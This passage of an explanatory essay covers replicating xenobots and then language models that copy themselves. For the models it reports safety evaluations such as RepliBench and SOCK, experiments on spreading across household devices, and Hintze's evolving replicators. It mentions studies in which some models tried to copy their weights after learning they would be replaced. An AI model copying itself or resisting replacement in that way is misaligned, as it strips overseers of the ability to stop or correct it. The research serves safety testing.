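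Levin answers the objection that the offspring really build themselves. He argues that people who make the first xenobots also rely on cells to stick together and develop, and that xenobots make the next ones in the same way. He calls this guided self-assembly. The description is fair, but it supports Timmer's view as much as Levin's. A person can also start the process by bringing cells together, so a parent xenobot is just one of several things that can do so, and the result is a round swimming cluster in either case. The parent pair in Penrose's wooden blocks did more, because it determined which kind of pair formed.

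Bongard disputes von Neumann's division between a machine and its description. Kriegman and colleagues had already acknowledged that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to a constructor, a copier, a controller or a blueprint. Bongard thinks this shows that the division is artificial. A xenobot's geometry determines how it moves and whether it helps to replicate, so "the shape is the tape". But the tape that holds von Neumann's description is useful because the machine copies it, and no xenobot copies its shape. When Blackiston carved a mouth into the parents, the offspring had none, so the mouth is not part of any code by Doubrovinski's test, which is whether offspring inherit a change. The parents do not pass on their genes either, since the offspring consist entirely of cells from other embryos, with their own complete genomes.

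Size might be a partial exception, because larger clusters tended to produce more generations. Even so, it faded with each round.

The dispute is therefore about how much a parent has to contribute to count as replicating. Round parents produce round swimmers that can sometimes produce more, which is enough for the broadest definitions of replication. The parents contribute movement, and the loose cells contribute nearly everything else, much as the supplied cubes did for the Cornell robot. C-shaped parents produce the most generations, but their offspring resemble them the least.

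Researchers also disagree about what to call the clusters. Levin told Tufts Now that people used to deny that xenobots were organisms because they did not replicate, and added, "Well, now they replicate." In the 2022 essay, Blackiston does not consider them organisms. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, argues against simply calling them organisms, robots or agents, and holds that it matters more whether the cells can rebuild the connections between what they sense and what they do. Kriegman writes that xenobots have no known mechanism for steering by what they sense. They therefore run into loose cells rather than looking for them.

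### What the replication was for

The team's first reason was scientific. Molecules can copy themselves by gathering parts, but nobody had seen whole cells or organisms do it. Kriegman and colleagues stress that the ability appeared within days, in cells that evolution had never selected for it. This reason holds up well because one successful generation is enough to show that the cells can do it. The team is more careful about the origin of life, saying that the clusters are not a model of it but may help show what conditions replication needs.

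Levin's main reason for the research is regenerative medicine. In the University of Vermont's announcement, he says that injuries, birth defects, cancer and ageing remain unsolved because nobody can predict and control what groups of cells will build. Xenobots are a cheap way to study that. But the argument supports studying xenobots in general more than studying their replication, because the replicating cells built the same round ball whatever shape the parent had.

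Tufts Now gives a more practical medical argument. People have to make the first xenobots painstakingly by hand, so bots that made thousands of copies would be far easier to use, for example to produce insulin or help repair a damaged spinal cord. The 2021 method does not save this work, because the slow part is carving special shapes, which the offspring lack. Making a round cluster takes one embryo and little more work than cutting out a cap and waiting. The 30 embryos that supplied loose cells for one dish could have become 30 full-sized clusters directly. Instead, they provided about 60,000 cells for 12 parents to gather, enough for at most 20 full-sized clusters.

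Kriegman and colleagues also hoped that replicators could do useful work while they multiplied. They simulated C-shaped clusters in dishes that contained loose wires, batteries and lights. The clusters sometimes completed a circuit by pushing a wire into place. After each round, the program divided the offspring between two new dishes. After 50 rounds, the clusters had switched on 5,024 lights, and the total was growing with the square of time. According to the curve the team fitted, the clusters would take about 12 rounds to overtake a robot arm that switched on four lights per round.

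This forecast assumes many more generations than real clusters have produced, and it needs an ever-growing supply of loose cells. The team points out that one female frog can lay thousands of eggs a day and that frogs reproduce, but frogs would then do most of the replicating. In 2022, Kriegman wrote that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet.

Bongard gave safety as his reason for the research, telling the University of Vermont that society needs to understand how to direct, speed up or stop self-replicating technology. He called xenobots an ideal system for learning this because they stay in a laboratory and are easy to kill, and he told Science Friday that they die out without a supply of loose cells. Some outsiders were less comfortable. *Xenobots* (2021), an article on a stem-cell blog, found no evidence that xenobots were safer than ordinary machines and raised concerns about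 future ones that might reproduce on their own. A commentary reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project warned that anything able to evolve is hard to control, and recommended biological machines that do a job and then die.

The xenobots of 2021 are close to what that commentary recommends. They die within two weeks and pass so little to their offspring that natural selection has almost nothing to act on. These features also limit what researchers can learn from them about dangerous replicators. Experiments with xenobots can show how shape, crowding or temperature affects the rate of copying, but not how to contain a replicator that finds its own materials or evolves to evade the controls.

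### Cell machines since 2021

Levin told Pioneer Works that the clusters might keep making piles indefinitely if they were fed, but that nobody knew. Later work has mostly pursued other questions.

Scientific American reports that some researchers found the xenobots' behaviour unsurprising, since amphibians are famous for regrowing lost body parts. In 2023 Levin and Gizem Gumuskaya addressed whether frogs were a special case by making "anthrobots", which grow from adult human airway cells and also swim with cilia. In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) followed them from formation to death. They found that anthrobots can heal themselves and that the cells become younger as an anthrobot forms, judging by chemical markers of ageing on their DNA. The work makes medical uses more plausible, because anthrobots might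 be made from a patient's own cells, but it concerns movement and repair, not copying.

Researchers have also added nerve cells to the frog clusters. The resulting "neurobots" of 2026 grow networks of connected, active neurons, but no two have the same network, probably because people implant the cells by hand. Haleh Fotowat, who led the work, told Advanced Science News that the team does not yet understand how the neurons organise themselves (*Scientists build living ‘neurobots’ that grow their own neural networks*). A xenobot that could sense loose cells and steer towards them would replicate much better than one that bumps into them, but neurobots are still far from being able to do this.

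Other biologists are working on cells that reproduce in the usual way. *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab* (Guenot, 2026) describes SpudCell, a laboratory-made cell that can feed, grow and divide, though experts say it is not truly autonomous.

The most direct progress towards Bongard's goal of control came in October 2026. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026) analysed 155 old recordings of xenobots that had each received one electrical pulse. Among the bots that were moving beforehand, 17 of the 19 that got a pulse of more than 220 seconds stopped within ten minutes, and none of the 22 that got 30 seconds or less did. Le and colleagues then trained a model to turn a written instruction, such as to keep the bot moving, into a pulse length. The model's output was correct for all 26 new instructions, although the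 only options were the shortest pulse and the longest.

Every bot in the recordings received a pulse, so the recordings show how the length of the pulse matters but not how a pulse compares with none. Since xenobots replicate only by moving, a long pulse would presumably also stop them from making piles. Testing that would require repeating the 2021 experiment with electrodes in the dish and checking that the current did not harm the loose cells.

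## Language models that reproduce themselves

Xenobots stop replicating when people stop supplying loose cells, whereas a language model that copied itself would need only another computer with enough memory, and many exist. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and stores what it has learned in an ordinary file as a long list of numbers called weights. If software carries out the commands it writes, the model becomes an agent that can operate a computer much as a person does.

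Safety researchers want to know whether an agent could copy itself without permission, and they hope it can't. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, has asked whether a language model can evolve. The two programmes have less in common than one might expect, because the easiest way for a model to copy itself doesn't allow it to evolve.

### Why safety researchers test for copying

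The operator of a misbehaving model can normally stop it by switching off its computer, but if the model has set up working copies elsewhere, someone has to find and stop them all. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI therefore include self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such a loss of control as uncertain but possibly catastrophic and irreversible, which is why the institute tracks self-replication.

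The Future of Life Institute developed the Asilomar AI Principles, number 22 of which is that AI systems designed to self-replicate should be strictly controlled. According to *More Recent Developments*, more than 3,800 AI researchers and others had endorsed the principles by about 2020.

However, nobody designs commercial language models to replicate, so principle 22, read literally, would not cover them. They acquire the relevant skills because companies train them to write software and operate computers. A model's abilities therefore matter more than its makers' intentions, and testing is the practical way to find out what it can do.

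### What the tests have found

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent could produce a separate, running copy of itself on a device it could access. A red line is a limit that developers should never let AI cross. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first evaluation to set the whole task. Earlier evaluations had tested the component skills and found models lacking in planning, problem-solving and persistence.

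*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 70% of attempts in the 2025 tests. But the agent already had direct access to the computer where the copy would run, and having to gain that access might well stop a real attempt. The Johns Hopkins robot of 2003 had a similar advantage, since people had laid out its parts along painted lines.

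The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, tests separate skills in four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model there, and keeping it running. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The leading models did better at the early stages than at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute stresses that the tasks are simplified and that models would probably still fail in real conditions.

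These averages do not give the chance of completing the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and a single failure ended the attempt, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It would do better if it could retry, and worse if failures drew attention to it. Some reported scores already include retries. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but a task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task has a better than even chance of passing it.

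Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, argued that a copy should also last and work in different settings. Their benchmark defines six levels of replication, from copying a file to managing copies across many systems, and six levels of persistence. The five tasks they have built so far go no higher than the third level of either. Eight models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

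SOCK also gives each model an overall score out of 100, and these ranged from 7.58 to 52.76. The ranking is odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks and came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two and tied for first. One reason is that the score rewards speed and low use of resources. Another is that it is a geometric mean, which a single poor result pulls down sharply. A model that scored 50 on four tasks and 1 on the fifth would get

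(50 × 50 × 50 × 50 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 23,

although its ordinary average is 40. Raizada and colleagues describe the score as a measure of efficiency, so the number of completed tasks is probably a better guide to danger.

Even that number is hard to interpret, for two reasons. Each SOCK task ends after one copy, so no copy has to make another. And companies keep the weights of models such as Claude on their own servers, so those agents could presumably copy only the software that connects them to the model. If the company cut off the service, both the parent and the copy would stop working.

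In May 2026 Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research reported that language models had copied themselves onto other computers in a test network and that some copies had made further copies. Jeffrey Ladish, the group's director, told The Guardian that people were "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Another expert compared the test environments to "soft jelly". According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts worried more about criminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own.

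### Small models on cheap devices

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that current large models are so expensive to store and run that their secret spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Smaller models would be easier to hide.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported on experiments with small models at Anthropic. They concluded that such models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, writing a 1,000-token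 plan would take about 43 minutes.

The third experiment used a closed network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a much more capable model with downloadable weights, completed the full copying cycle and reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

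The researchers acknowledge that the network test was easier than real life in two ways. The simulated devices lacked normal security, so the result is an upper limit. They were also too small to run the model directing the copying, so it stayed on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the free operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication and that the setup was engineered to succeed, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

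Kurtzer is right about the network test. The model that did the planning never moved, so the system lacked closure of information, like a lunar factory that people control by radio from Earth. The experiments show most of the necessary abilities separately. A capable model can direct the copying, and cheap devices can run a small model slowly. The forecast depends on the same small model being able to direct the copying while running on such devices, which nobody has yet shown.

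Even then, growth would be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect each doubling to take days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month if suitable devices did not run out and nobody removed any copies. That would leave some time to respond, but the copies could not all be switched off from one central point. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic advised strengthening such systems so that agents could not spread as easily.

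### Whether models try, and who acts on the results

A model that can copy itself may never try to. The UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite two studies in which some models tried in particular circumstances. In one, more than half of the models tried when experimenters put them under operational pressure. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that developers would replace them. The studies show that models can try to copy themselves without being explicitly asked. They do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the experimenters had arranged the circumstances.

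Two leading companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules while the scores have risen. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then from 2024 as a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company may release a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory still treats self-replication as a major risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among five "critical dimensions" and adds a test in which the model has limited resources.

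These changes weaken the defensive case for the tests. A test protects people only if somebody acts on a bad result, and at these two companies a bad result no longer automatically leads to any particular action. Governments and the makers of vulnerable devices can still treat it as a warning.

### Whether copying a file counts

Nobody calls a spreadsheet a replicator when its owner copies it. Copying a language model's weights is no harder, so one might dismiss self-reproducing models as a trivial subject.

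The copying itself is trivial, and Raizada and colleagues put copying a local file at the lowest of their levels. They argue that copying to another machine is much more complex and more relevant to risk. An agent also differs from a spreadsheet or a photocopied letter because it issues the copying commands itself, and the copying would stop if somebody removed the agent. Easy copying makes such agents less safe, because more copies can be running and people have a harder time stopping them.

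The objection is stronger for a biologist. Hintze uses a definition of life that requires reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. A model that copies its own weight file meets only the first requirement. Because every copy is identical, selection has no differences to act on and the lineage cannot adapt.

Hintze adds that selection itself favours more accurate copying, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful and a replicator that makes fewer errors usually leaves more working offspring. A language model, unlike an organism, can eliminate copying errors altogether, so Hintze needed a method of reproduction that inevitably introduced errors in order to study evolution.

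### A genome that trains its own reader

In Hintze's main design, the offspring inherits a string of text called the genome, S, and has to learn everything else. The genome does two jobs, like the description in von Neumann's constructor. It is a program that trains a new model, and it is also the text that the new model learns. Each generation has four steps:

1. The environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs S as a program.
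2. The program creates a new model and trains it to recite S after the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the trained model this prompt and records what it writes.
4. The recorded text, S′, becomes the genome of the next generation.

The box picks each character at random, using the probabilities the model has learned, so it occasionally picks a wrong one. These errors are the mutations, and a model can reduce them only by memorising its genome better.

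The box supplies the computer, the programming language and the sampling, and Hintze compares this to a cell supplying the machinery a virus needs. The box does not inspect genomes or decide what the offspring will be. Each program runs without network access and cannot read the files of other organisms. These restrictions protect the computer and prevent an offspring from copying its parent's weights.

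The first genome was 1,791 characters long and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the genome and the rest of the code under Hintze's direction. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations of 20 offspring each. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies. If errors are independent, 43 exact copies in 60 implies roughly one wrong character in 5,400.

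All the mutations in this lineage were fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. In one case, a model saved itself under a misspelled name and the box could not find it. To test whether mutations could pass to later generations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which are copied with the program but don't affect how it runs. A mutation then changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

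Hintze also asked other models to write a genome of this kind. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized models with downloadable weights. None of a further 18 models, most of them smaller, did. Writing such a replicator therefore requires a capable model, but several models can do it.

### What selection improved and what drifted

To see whether selection could improve the copying, Hintze started again with a deliberately poor replicator. It trained so slowly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 "genes", lines of simple arithmetic that set the model's size, how fast it learned and other properties. A mutation could damage one of these lines without breaking the program.

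A population of 100 competed for computing power. Each organism had a budget B, spent C of it on its own training, and paid R for each offspring, which gave it

k = (B − C)/R

offspring, rounded down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1 (in trillions of operations), the ancestor produced 24. The box then drew 100 of all the offspring at random to form the next generation. Nobody scored the copies for accuracy, but an organism that copied itself badly left few offspring that worked.

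Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations, each of which disabled two genes by deleting a line break, account for the rise. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. The experiment followed a single population, and selection mostly removed handicaps that Hintze had built in. The result still shows that copying errors can supply useful variation, which perfect file copying never does.

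In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model used extremely few resources and took 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze then followed three lineages whose genomes carried something extra:

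| Extra content | Did selection act on it directly? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An abridged short story | No | It shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes in 300 steps and lost its title |
| 100 questions with answers | No | 26 changed in 300 steps, and the model then answered 84 of the 100 correctly |
| A controller for a simple game | Yes | It played perfectly after 107 steps |

The game required an agent to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. The agent had to remember what it had seen because there was a blind spot between its sensors. The controller consisted of 64 letters, and Hintze trained the model to make uncertain predictions for those letters alone, so that they varied while the rest of the genome stayed mostly intact. The lineage reached a perfect score after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

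This is the clearest case of adaptation in the study, but the controller improved no faster than in an ordinary evolutionary program without a language model. The model made copies with an adjustable level of error and added no useful information about the game.

The content that was not under selection decayed. The story may not have drifted entirely by chance, since shorter genomes took fewer resources to copy and selection in that lineage favoured them for it. In the game-playing lineage, where resource use did not affect selection, even the replicating machinery deteriorated. One mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and a later one left the lineage unable to write three of the controller's 12 possible letters. A model that evolved this way would keep an ability only as long as it helped the model to reproduce, and the same would presumably apply to any safety training.

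### When the weights are the genome

Training a new model in every generation is slow, so Hintze tried the reverse arrangement, in which the child inherits the weights. The model writes a program that copies its weights and changes a few of them at random, and the altered weights then determine what program the child writes. This takes no longer than copying a file, but it produces variation.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, using the same block-catching game. The surviving organisms improved from 50% to only 57–60% on average. The copying code took up most of the text that each model wrote, so most mutations that had any effect damaged that code rather than the controller. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

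Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped evolving. In each, the models had begun to write two extra characters, "#0", in the line that altered the weights. The computer ignored the rest of the line as a comment, so every child was an exact copy. These lineages spread because none of their offspring carried a fatal mutation. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which identical children had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

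This supports Hintze's argument about perfect copies, because the populations arrived at them unaided. It does not prove that every lineage that copies its weights would do the same. The models had about 10,000 weights each, and a mutation method that spared the copying code might do better, as the game controller did when only its own letters varied.

### Why a large model cannot afford to teach a child

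A useful language model holds far more information than it could write out in a genome, unlike Hintze's small models, which held little beyond their genomes. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ordinary language models, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. It does not store that text word for word, so a child that does not inherit its weights has to learn from text that the parent generates.

Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B. The model was too small to write a suitable genome, so Hintze first trained it to recite one. The child started with random weights and learned from up to two billion tokens of its parent's output. It learned the genome well, and after about one billion tokens, most of its own offspring's genomes worked.

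The child model learned much less of everything else. On standard tests, it recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. If guessing scored 25% and the parent scored 55%, for example, the child would score about 35%. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's advantage no matter how much text the child is trained on, though a straight line fits the data equally well. The child mostly did not learn subjects that rarely appeared in the parent's text, and later generations would probably lose more.

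Even this poor copy took two days on a data-centre chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, so 100 such copies would take one consumer card about four and a half years. The smallest model that could write a replicator for itself was 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B. If training time rose in proportion to size, one copy trained on two billion tokens would take about three months on the data-centre chip, assuming the chip could hold it at all.

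Hintze suggests another method but did not test it. A model could easily copy its weights and then train the copy further on a collection of text that it inherits and varies. Offspring would keep most of what their parents knew but could still differ from one another. Safety researchers have most reason to watch this method because it would combine easy copying with the ability to adapt.

### Whether the research spreads the danger

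Anyone who demonstrates a dangerous kind of replication also shows others that it is possible, and perhaps how to do it. Researchers differ widely in how much they publish. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its scores but withholds the details of high-risk tasks. Another team removed parts of its paper on a self-replicating agent before publication, as Clark reports in *Import AI 467*. Raizada and colleagues released their whole benchmark so that others could reproduce the results and compare new models by the same standard.

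Hintze printed the genomes in full and promises to release the code, but also warns that someone could soon evolve a small replicator to exploit a security weakness. He recommends precautions like those of the box and ends the paper by asking AI models that read it not to make themselves evolve, though neither measure would stop a person who wanted to misuse the work.

The main reply to the objection is that defenders need warning and that others may find the same methods anyway. This justifies publishing results, but a manufacturer doesn't need a working replicator to decide to secure its television boxes. Too much secrecy also makes research harder to judge. Critics could assess Anthropic's network test only because Zhou and Freeman had disclosed how they simplified it.

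The best compromise is probably to publish a test's scores and conditions, and to give its working parts only to people who need to check them. SOCK's current tasks are simple enough that releasing them probably helped attackers little. Releasing tests for its highest levels would be much harder to justify.
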